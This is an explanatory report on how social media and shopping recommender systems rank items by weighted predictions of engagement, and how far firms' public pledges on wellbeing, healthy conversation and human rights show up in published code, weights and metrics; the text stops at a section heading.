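# What recommender and ranking systems optimise, and how that compares with what firms promise

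## How a feed is ranked and where a promise could enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting what that person will do. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), pick the next video on YouTube and arrange the products in online shops. Nobody could look through everything these services hold, so each system needs a rule for what to show first. The ranking objective is what the firm builds and tunes that rule to increase. It is usually some form of engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

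Firms that run ranking systems tell the public that they protect wellbeing, keep debate healthy, respect human rights or treat sellers fairly. A stated commitment is a public promise, policy or sworn statement about the social effects or aims of a firm's products. Even a sincere commitment may not affect the order of a feed. A calculation sets that order, and a commitment affects it only if someone has built the commitment into the calculation or into the way the firm revises the calculation.

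### One request, start to finish

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the typical design of a feed from company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaks. In that design, by the time someone opens the app, automated moderation has already removed items that break the platform's rules and flagged others to be placed lower later. Millions of items may be left. Candidate generation then cuts these to roughly 500 that might plausibly interest the user, with methods that need little enough computation to run on every item.

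X (2026) describes the rest of the path in unusual detail in the documentation accompanying its "For You" feed code. In the May 2026 version, candidates come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same kind, and the system returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system looks up each candidate's author, text and media, and drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words.

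For each remaining post, a neural network then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking and pausing to read. Four of the fifteen are negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The network scores each post independently of the others in the batch. A further step combines each post's predictions into one number.

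X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that a prolific account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The system sorts the remaining posts, keeps the top of the list, runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and gore, and then inserts ads. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of the code X released in August 2026, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35, with the other 15 kept as replacements for posts that fail the last check.

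Shops and video services use much the same sequence. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) explains that the process is split into stages for speed, because a method that takes minutes to return a better list is useless to someone waiting for a page. Ranking can only reorder the items that candidate generation selects, so it never scores an excellent item that the quick early search missed.

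### The scoring formula

The step that combines the predictions is, in its general form, a weighted sum:

**score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)**

Here *u* is the user in a given context (time of day, device, recent activity), *i* is the item, and *a* is an action the system predicts. P(a | u, i) is the model's estimate of the probability that the user will take action *a* if shown the item. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight, wₐ, which is negative for actions that signal dislike, and Σ means "add up over all actions". Thorburn and colleagues call the whole expression a value model and find the same basic structure in every major news and social media recommender for which public information exists.

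In an invented example with two posts, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 5. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. B ranks first, though the user is more likely to enjoy A enough to like it. If both actions had a weight of 1, A would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07.

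The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done, so a weight of 5 on replies does not make one actual reply worth five actual likes. A large weight may also reflect how rare an action is rather than how much the firm cares about it. People rarely report posts, for example, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and needs a large weight to change the score noticeably.

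Real formulas are longer. Some terms are expected quantities, such as seconds of viewing, instead of probabilities. Others are scores that are the same for every viewer, such as the estimated chance that the item is spam. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the full algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent changes to the weights. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems with no explicit sum. Their engineers assign a value to each type of past behaviour and then train a neural network to predict that value directly, so the weights are contained in the training data.

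### Four levels of objective

The claim that a platform "optimises for engagement" can mean any of four things, and a firm can truthfully deny it in one sense even when it is true in another.

The lowest is the training target of the prediction models. Engineers fit these models to records of past behaviour and aim for accuracy, which means that about three in a hundred of the posts given a 3% chance of a reply should get one. This training does nothing to increase replies, but it limits which outcomes the rest of the system can use, because an outcome that no model predicts cannot receive a weight.

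The next level is the weights, which express the firm's preferences by setting how much each prediction counts. Staff may set them by judgement, vary them from user to user, or let a program search for values that raise some further measure such as retention (whether people keep coming back). Cunningham and colleagues explain that this search is difficult because experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by hidden differences between the people compared. So a firm usually cannot prove that its weights are the right ones, even on its own commercial terms. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) make a related argument in *Agentic AI*, where they regard the choice of a metric as political because a party with interests in the outcome picked it from several workable options.

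Firms use metrics to decide which changes to a ranking system, including its weights, to keep. To test a higher weight on replies, for example, a firm runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares the average of each metric between the groups. Because assignment is random, any difference too large for chance to explain is an effect of the change. Launch tests usually run for one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Moehring and colleagues write that a platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year and keep dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommendation algorithms. If a firm keeps the changes that raise viewing time and drops those that lower it, over a few years the feed will come to favour viewing time, even if the ranking formula has no term for it.

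An improvement that people come to appreciate over a year can look like a failure after two weeks. Many platforms therefore also keep a holdout group, a set of users who go without the new features for months, to check the combined effect of all the launches.

Firms rarely base a launch decision on a single number. A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit if it is to launch. For example, a firm might launch a change that raises viewing time, provided that the share of users who say they were bullied does not rise by more than half a percent. A guardrail can block a change that worsens the measure, but it gives no advantage to one that improves it. How much it blocks depends on statistics that outsiders seldom ask about. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations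 over one to six months. By the usual power calculation (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. If the limit in practice is "no statistically significant harm", almost any change will pass a test with too few answers.

The top level is the goals of teams and executives. Many technology firms write these as "objectives and key results": a goal and a few numbers for judging whether the team reached it, sometimes with pay attached. Zou and Sun write that the commercial aim behind these goals is, for shops, mostly to maximise the total value of goods sold, and for news, video and music services, to get people to stay longer and return. Goals can differ between levels of the same company. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that leaders care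 most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it, but teams often get short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a slightly different hierarchy. It starts at the scoring formula and divides the goals into those that a team must meet over six to twelve months, measured against a holdout group, and the headline figures for a team or the whole company, such as daily users and revenue.

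### Where a commitment could enter

The most direct way to build a promise into a ranking is to add a new prediction target. Servers don't record wellbeing, so a firm has to find a measurable stand-in. *Beyond Engagement*, the report of a 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes the common method. The platform asks a small sample of users a question such as whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the predicted answer to the ranking formula with its own weight, alongside clicks and likes. This is now ordinary practice, and five of the seven platforms at the later workshop were already using such surveys. The stand-in can be weak, though. People tire of surveys, and those who answer are not typical. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about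 0.2, which means they accounted for some 4% of the variation. Wording matters too. Posts can easily qualify as "worth your time", so the question hardly separates good posts from very good ones.

A firm can change a weight without new data. For example, a firm worried about hostile arguments could reduce the weight on predicted replies, for all posts or only for political ones.

Filters and demotions apply to particular kinds of item. A filter removes an item however high its predicted engagement. A demotion subtracts from the item's score or scales it down, so a sufficiently engaging post could still rank first. A promise to "reduce" something is generally a promise to demote it, and its effect depends on the size of the penalty.

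The remaining two routes don't change the formula. A firm can make the commitment a guardrail metric, so that a launch can be blocked for breaching it. It can also make the commitment a team goal, so that somebody's review or bonus depends on it and engineers look for changes that serve it. Of the five routes, a team goal is probably the strongest over time and the hardest to see from outside.

What an outsider can see depends on whether they have the code, the feed as users get it, or papers from inside the firm.

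| Where the commitment enters | Trace in published code | Trace in the feed | Trace in internal papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction target | An extra prediction and its term in the formula | Items that users rate well move up, if the weight is large enough | The survey question, the number of answers, the model's accuracy |
| Changed weight | The number, if the firm publishes its live settings | A shift in the mix of posts around the date of the change | The reason for it, and what tests showed |
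| Filter or demotion | The rule, or the name of the classifier behind it | Items of that kind vanish or sink | Thresholds, error rates, exemptions |
| Guardrail metric | Usually none | None directly; the effect is a change that never arrived | Launch reviews and experiment records |
| Team goal | None | At most a slow drift over many launches | Goal documents and bonus criteria |

Even published code reveals less than it seems to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that a published formula comes without the A/B test results, so readers learn the weights but not their effects. X's August 2026 release goes further, since outsiders can run the ranker and the scoring themselves, as the company's Keith Coleman told TechCrunch in remarks carried by Slashdot. But where a trained model makes the selection, a preference may not appear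 in any line of code. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged an earlier 2026 release less transparent than it first appeared, because a trained model had taken over the selection.

Moehring and colleagues found in 2025 that no platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge its ranking teams. They want disclosure to be compulsory and audited, since a firm could easily publish one set of metrics and judge its staff by another.

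### When the promise and engagement conflict

A firm can build a promise into its ranking system without changing the order of posts. Posts A and B from the earlier example scored 0.15 and 0.19 on likes and replies. The system might also predict a 60% chance that this user would say A was worth their time, and a 30% chance for B. If that survey prediction has a weight of 0.05, A's score rises to 0.18 and B's to 0.205, so B still ranks first. With a weight of 0.5, A ranks first by 0.45 to 0.34. A overtakes B once the weight exceeds about 0.13, which is B's lead on engagement divided by A's lead on the survey (0.04 ÷ 0.30). A firm using a weight of 0.05 could accurately say that its ranking takes account of what people find worthwhile, even though the survey prediction doesn't change the order of these two posts.

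The test of a stated commitment is whether it changes which item ranks higher when it conflicts with engagement. When the two agree, the feed looks the same whether or not the firm built the promise into the ranking, so only conflicts are informative. The same test applies higher up, to launch decisions and team goals. For launches, it is whether the firm has ever shipped a change that reduced engagement but served the promise, or dropped one that raised engagement but worked against the promise. For goals, it is whether the firm still counts a team as successful when it meets its engagement target but misses the target tied to the promise.

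"Engagement" needs a time span here, because demoting clickbait may reduce clicks this week but bring people back next year. In that case the demotion serves both the promise and the business, and looks like a loss only in the short-run measure. Cunningham and colleagues list several other reasons for a platform to favour quality, including advertisers, regulators, app stores and ethics. Outsiders can't tell from a demotion which reason lay behind it, so the question is about effects and leaves motive open. It also leaves out promises that a firm keeps by other means, such as a reminder to take a break or a setting that turns personalisation off. These can matter to the people who use them, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use the ranking controls, and the rest get the default order.

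## What firms have promised and how testable it is

An outsider can check a promise only if the firm said what it would measure, what level would count as success, when it would reach that level and who would verify the result. Most of the best-known promises about feeds leave out nearly all of these details.

### The pledges

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he wanted time on the service to be "time well spent". He was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. In the post, as reported in HotHardware's *Facebook Rethinks News Feed To Prioritize Interactions With Friends And Family*, he said users would see more from friends, family and groups and less from businesses, brands and media, and conceded that some measures of engagement would fall. Adam Mosseri, who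 ran News Feed at the time, described the aim as a feed "less about consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018).

This promise concerned Facebook's internal workings more directly than most, because Zuckerberg announced a new team goal. He did not define "meaningful", but Facebook's staff defined it internally with a metric and a set of weights, which outsiders later learned about from leaked documents.

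Three weeks after the post, Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook had cut time on the service by roughly 50 million hours a day (Nieman Lab, 2018). Fortune (2018) put the drop at about 5%. Spread over some 1.4 billion daily users, the cut was about two minutes each. The figure came with the results for the last quarter of 2017, when Facebook had started showing fewer viral videos, so it is of little use for judging the change announced in January. It is decent evidence that the firm would give up some viewing time, but it doesn't show whether people spent the remaining time any better.

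In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, committed the company to a "rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" for the health of public conversation, and to publishing the results, in posts reproduced in Philstar's *Twitter CEO asks for help fixing 'civility' on Twitter* (2018). He admitted that Twitter did not yet know what to measure. Twitter invited outside experts to propose measures by 13 April and offered as a model four indicators from Cortico, a non-profit research group: shared attention, shared reality, variety of opinion, and receptivity. Its terms allowed it to cancel the exercise or fund nobody, and it offered researchers only public data. They could have used this data to measure how people talked on Twitter, but could hardly have measured how ranking affected those conversations. Dorsey repeated the commitment to a Senate committee that September (*Testimony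 of Jack Dorsey*, 2018).

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would begin recommending less "borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways", but it set no target for the reduction. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of 9/11. The videos would stay on the site and in search results. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content and started with a very small set of videos in the United States.

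YouTube's June post, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), added a date for reaching more countries, the end of 2019, and reported a first result. Watch time that such videos got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the US. The same post on Google's India blog instead reports a fall of over 50% in the *number of views*. The two measures can differ, because people could click half as often but watch for longer each time. By December, YouTube (2019) was reporting more than 30 changes and an average drop of 70%. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* (2019), that figure covered watch time among people who did not subscribe to the channels, and YouTube was extending the system to eight more countries.

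TikTok has made wellbeing commitments about both what it recommends and how long teenagers watch. In December 2021 it wrote that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness, which might be harmless individually but not in a cluster. It did not say how it would measure similarity or how many similar videos it would allow in a run. In March 2023 it announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who must enter a passcode to keep watching after that. Anyone can confirm the limit by opening a teenager's account, but it does not change the order in which videos appear.

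Under Elon Musk, X (formerly Twitter) has a different aim from the one Dorsey announced. Musk at first wanted to optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes" (quoted by Gizmodo). In January 2025 he wrote that the goal was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", and complained that negativity was adding to user time but not to unregretted time (posts reprinted by Social Media Today, 2025). The distinction is a good one, and few executives have drawn it so plainly, but Musk did not specify how X measures regret (PR Daily, *New social media features and updates to know this week*, 2025). He did once poll users on whether their feed had improved over six months. However, the shares that Gizmodo printed for "better", "the same" and "worse" add up to more than 103%, and people who had given up on the site were unlikely to vote.

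X's stated aim has kept changing. In June 2026 Musk called for "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", and his head of product, Nikita Bier, wanted X to show posts that preserve long-term relationships instead of optimising only for consumption, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). By October X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better predictions of viewing time would make the count of user-seconds more accurate. Completed reading is some evidence that a post was worth the time, though people also finish posts they regret reading.

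### Meta's human rights policy and the UN Guiding Principles

Facebook, now Meta, adopted a human rights policy in March 2021. In the current version, Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy*, the company commits to respecting human rights as set out in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and people whose rights a business has harmed should have access to a remedy.

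Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company must first commit publicly to respecting rights. It must then look for the harm its business may do (the principles call this due diligence), act on what it finds, track whether the action worked, and report. Meta's 2021 human rights report cites Principle 15 for the idea that companies must "know and show" that they respect rights. No court or inspector enforces these requirements. The company's launch post, carried by Opinio Juris as *Facebook's Commitment to Human Rights* (2021), stresses that companies are not states and have no treaty obligation to protect rights.

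If the principles were applied to a feed, a firm that found its ranking was spreading incitement would have to change the ranking and check that the change had helped. Meta also adopts the principles' method of prioritising harms by their likelihood and severity, where severity means a harm's scope, its scale and whether it can be put right. Launch tests compare averages, so a change that slightly pleases most users but endangers a few thousand could pass. Prioritising by severity would put the danger to those few thousand first.

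Meta's policy does not mention feed ranking. The commitments with set timetables are to publish a report every year and to undergo an independent assessment every two years as a member of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology firms, rights groups, investors and academics concerned with free expression and privacy. Meta's recent statements on wellbeing are mostly about settings. The digital well-being passage in Meta's *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) describes Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees, and send daily time reminders.

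### Sorting the promises

The table runs from the hardest promise to test to the easiest.

| Promise | Metric | Threshold | Date | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2021: fewer runs of similar videos | None | None | None | Nobody named |
| Facebook, 2018: time well spent | None in public | None | None | Nobody named |
| X, 2025: unregretted user-seconds | Named, with no measure of regret | None | None | Nobody named |
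| Twitter, 2018: healthier conversation | Promised for later | None | None for results | Outside experts |
| YouTube, 2019: fewer borderline recommendations | Watch time from recommendations (from June) | None | End of 2019, for more countries | YouTube itself |
| Meta, 2021: human rights policy | A published report; an assessment | None | Every year; every two years | An independent assessor, for the second |
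| TikTok, 2023: limit for under-18s | Minutes a day | 60 | 2023 | Anyone with a teenager's account |

The promises get easier to test as they get further from the order of the feed. The last two rows concern a report and a reminder. Of the promises about ranking itself, YouTube's is the most checkable, and it makes a useful contrast with Musk's:

| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds." (X, January 2025) | "bring this updated system to more countries by the end of 2019" (YouTube, June 2019) |

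YouTube wrote only that it was "looking to" expand to new countries by the end of 2019, and by its own account it did. Outsiders can check whether it announced new countries, but they can't recompute the 70% figure because only YouTube knows which videos its system counted as borderline. Musk's goal is harder to test because it has no deadline, and either a rise or a fall in time spent on X would be consistent with it.

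### What Ranking Digital Rights finds

Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology firms on their public human rights disclosures since 2015. Its latest index of platforms covers 14 firms and 43 services (*Executive Summary*, 2025); the 2026 edition covers telecoms companies. Researchers work through 58 indicators, each made up of several questions, and give 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial and nothing for none. The organisation's *Methods & Standards* explains that a second team checks the answers and the firms can comment, but only public documents count. A firm therefore gets full marks for a well-described practice even if it achieves nothing, and no credit for a good practice it hasn't made public.

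In Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025), no firm scored above 50% overall. The average on a set of questions about algorithms was 21%, with Meta at 27%, X at 21% and Amazon at 8%. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, led with 38%, according to a summary in Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. Ndiwalana writes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that in 2025, as in 2020 and 2022, the researchers found evidence that fewer than half the firms assess the human rights impact of their algorithms, and that only Samsung had made an explicit human rights commitment covering how it develops and uses them.

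Meta had the highest governance score, 64%. But Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Platforms, Inc* did not count the company's statement that human rights "guide" its work on AI as an explicit commitment, and found little information about impact assessments of its algorithms. TikTok gave the fullest explanation of how its recommender works. It also claimed to assess human rights impacts but gave no details, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *ByteDance Ltd*.

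X's score in the Ranking Digital Rights index fell by almost 15 points, the largest drop in the index's history. After Musk took the company private, it eliminated its human rights team and stopped disclosing who oversees human rights. The platform still has a commitment to respect human rights, but its parent company has made none (Ranking Digital Rights, *Score changes since 2022*, 2025).

The scores cover policies in force on 1 August 2024, so they miss the risk reports that large platforms published under EU law that November. The five questions in Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* cover whether a firm discloses that it uses algorithms to rank, how it does so and with which variables, what users can control, whether ranking is on by default, and whether people can opt in. A firm could answer all five perfectly without revealing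 what its ranking is meant to increase. Moehring and colleagues want firms to publish much more, including the team metrics, their ranking weights and their measures of long-term value to users. Low scores on the index are therefore a bad sign, since these are the easier questions, but a high score would not make a promise about ranking testable.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists call a gap between formal commitment and practice decoupling. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies, offices and procedures partly because the people around them expect it. Having them brings legitimacy even when they don't help with the work. When a policy gets in the way of the work, an organisation can follow it at the work's expense, drop it and lose legitimacy, or keep it and let the work go on separately.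 Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations do the last of these, and protect the arrangement by keeping goals vague and avoiding close inspection. If they are right, we should expect firms under public pressure to make vague pledges even when nobody is lying.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries the policy out, sometimes at real expense, but the practice has little to do with the intended result. They thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders now demand evidence of activity, which makes it harder to adopt a policy only for show, while results remain hard to measure.

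A firm that promises to rank for wellbeing might never build a wellbeing prediction into its feed. Code or internal documents could reveal this gap between policy and practice. The firm might instead build the prediction and give it substantial weight, yet leave people no better off. Only a study of users would show this gap between means and ends. Ranking Digital Rights' method is particularly weak at detecting the second kind of gap, because a firm could score well if it carefully assessed its algorithms every year but changed nothing.

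The distinction also matters for blame, because a firm that never tried has broken its word, while one that tried and failed may have done everything it promised. Critics who treat the two alike give firms a reason to promise only to follow procedures.

### By which standard

The simplest way to judge a firm is to compare what its ranking system does with what the firm promised. Critics can do this without agreeing with the firm, or with each other, about what a good feed would be. But this standard favours firms that promise little. A firm can meet it by deleting a promise or wording it so loosely that nothing could break it, and neither change helps users.

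Firms must meet their legal duties whatever they have promised. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. A voluntary statement can also have legal force, because consumer law commonly forbids firms to mislead their customers. But a firm can obey the law and still fail to respect human rights, for example if a government orders a platform to hide the government's critics. In Opinio Juris' *Facebook's Answers to Questions about its Human Rights Policy* (2021), Facebook told scholars that some legal frameworks are in line with human rights principles and "many aren't".

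Firms have some moral obligations that depend on neither a promise nor a statute. If a firm knows that its ranking keeps sending self-harm videos to depressed teenagers, it has a reason to stop even if it never promised anything about wellbeing. Similarly, every business has a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles, whether or not it has committed to the Principles as Meta has. Moral obligation is the most demanding standard and the most contested, because people disagree about what firms owe anyone when they rank a feed, beyond the clearest cases.

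People have long disputed how much a firm owes beyond the law. Milton Friedman's 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, argued that executives are employees of the owners and should make money for them while "conforming to the basic rules of the society", in both law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social cause in effect taxes the owners and decides how to spend the proceeds, without a mandate from voters. He did not object to good works that pay for themselves, though he thought it hypocritical to call them social responsibility. Zuckerberg's case to investors in 2018 fits this view, because he said the changes would make the business stronger over the long term.

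On Friedman's view, a voluntary promise gives users no new claim on the owners' money, but customers, advertisers and investors learn from it what they are getting. Because he ruled out deception and fraud, a firm that makes such a promise must intend to keep it. Investors sometimes act on these promises. In Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies* (2025), investors responded to the 2025 index by pressing technology firms over unmet human rights commitments. Friedman's argument is weaker where the rules lag behind the product, or where firms help to write them. Meta also fits it poorly, because insiders' shares carry ten votes each and the wishes of "the owners" are largely Zuckerberg's.

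R. Edward Freeman set out the rival view in *Strategic Management* (1984) that managers must take account of everyone who can affect the firm or is affected by it. For a platform, that includes users, people who post, sellers, and arguably bystanders who never use it. On this view, these groups have claims before the firm promises anything, so a promise mainly makes an existing duty specific and gives people something to hold the firm to.

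The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager told to serve every group, with no rule for trading one off against another, has no way to make a reasoned decision and can justify almost any choice. Ranking engineers face the same problem because a scoring formula needs a numerical weight for each thing it counts. A pledge that stated how much engagement the firm would give up for wellbeing would do much to answer Jensen's objection, but none of the pledges above states this.

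## What published code and engineering papers reveal

A scoring formula specifies how much of one outcome the firm will give up for another, a number that the pledges leave out. Twitter published such numbers in 2023, and X did so again in 2026. YouTube has published none, though its engineers have described in papers what their models predict.

### Twitter's 2023 weights

On 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of its recommendation code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its announcement, reproduced in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), described openness as a responsibility of "the town square of the internet", but Twitter withheld its training data and trained models. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web tool built on the release, the main code had zeros as placeholders for the weights used to score tweets, and staff could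 set the real values without changing the code. But Twitter listed actual values in a second repository, in a file about the model that scored them.

Twitter soon revised that file. It called the original weights a legacy set and replaced them to avoid confusion, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Early commentary can therefore conflict with the file as it now stands. For instance, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's CSMaP, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, which is double the revised figure. That may be the original value. It may also be a slip, since 27 is the ratio of a reply to a *like* in the revised file. The revised version, used here throughout, has ten weights:

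| What the model predicts the user will do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply, and have the author engage with the reply | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to something there | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to something in it | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of the video | 0.005 |
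| Ask to see less of this, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for one user. Post A is a photograph of a rescued dog. Post B is a sneering remark about people who let their children use phones. The probabilities below are invented, and any terms not shown are zero.

| Action | Weight | A: chance | A: points | B: chance | B: points |
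|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.02% | −0.015 | 0.2% | −0.148 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| **Score** | | | **0.169** | | **0.385** |

B scores more than twice as high as A, although the user is five times as likely to like A and ten times as likely to reject or report B. Nearly all of B's score comes from the 4% chance of a reply. The gap grows if B's author tends to argue back, because a 1% chance of an exchange with the author would add 0.75, about twice B's current score.

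The penalties can change the ranking. If the predicted chance of negative feedback on B were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, B's score would fall to 0.163 and A would rank first. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the large negative weight because it lets people improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want. But someone who replies to a post out of annoyance and does nothing else raises the score of similar posts, because the formula gives friendly and angry replies the same weight.

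Dorsey's 2018 promise was about the *health* of conversation, and the indicators Twitter offered as a model included receptivity and variety of opinion. None of the ten predictions measures either. They mostly reward the amount of conversation, with negative feedback as a rough check on its quality.

### X's releases in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm, including the code that selects ads, within seven days and to publish it again every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code appeared on 20 January.

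X had replaced the old ranking model with one it calls Phoenix, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted its design from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released. Phoenix uses a list of the user's recent actions on X to predict what the user will do with each candidate post, much as a chatbot uses the preceding words to predict the next one.

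The older system also relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features. These are facts that an engineer thought relevant and wrote code to calculate, such as how often the user had interacted with an author. X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and left the model to find relevant patterns in users' histories.

The last step in X's ranking was still a weighted sum. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces the function, which multiplies each of 18 predictions by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. X's own documentation named 15 actions. Each weight had a name, such as "reply weight", but no value. The published model was not the live one either, and the accompanying file, *Phoenix* (2026), described it as example code.

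X's second release, on 15 May, included a small trained model with two layers. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), a web page that compares several chatbots' readings of the code, called the model a toy and noted that X had withheld the production version. X again left out the scoring weights. A newsletter with almost the same title, *X just open sourced its algorithm*, pointed out that the scoring formula referred to a settings file that X had not included.

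Some accounts gave numbers anyway. Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* reported that in the May code a repost was worth about 20 likes, a reply 13.5 and a bookmark 10. These figures cannot have come from that code. The 13.5 appears to be the 2023 reply weight, misread as a multiple of a like.

X published its working scoring weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). TechCrunch's report, carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, confirms that the release included the parameters for weighting different signals. The marketing agency Foreground Digital copied the values in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and they match those JOPR and Antipov took from the same code. X has since changed some of them. The last column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows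 each release.

| Predicted action | 2023 (revised) | August 2026 | Around 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | Not listed | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | Not given |
| Reply, where user and author follow each other | Not listed | 20 | 20 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | Not given |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Each second of viewing | Not listed | 0.004 | Not given |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mute and block) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
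| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights in the same column matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the feed unchanged. A change to a single weight is therefore easy to misread. The latest "not interested" penalty, which Mick presents as tougher, is 29% larger than in August. But the weight of a like grew by 42% over the same months, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The weight of a reply from a mutual follower did not change, so the penalty has grown relative to that.

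With the August weights, A overtakes B, scoring 0.134 to B's 0.120 if all of B's negative feedback is "not interested". This partly supports a claim by Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product. After Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) publicised a critical study of the feed, he confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and added, "This is no longer true", as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. But in August a reply still had ten times the weight of a like, down from 27 times. And if the user and the author follow each other, the higher reply weight puts B ahead again, by 0.720 to 0.209.

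X's claim to have removed hand-built features applies to what goes into the model. Staff still set many numbers by hand to adjust the model's outputs. According to JOPR, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%, and can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. X also runs 26 more checks on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow than on posts from accounts they do. X's policy choices are easiest to see in these rules, and the 2023 release had similar ones.

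### Do the weights contain Musk's goal?

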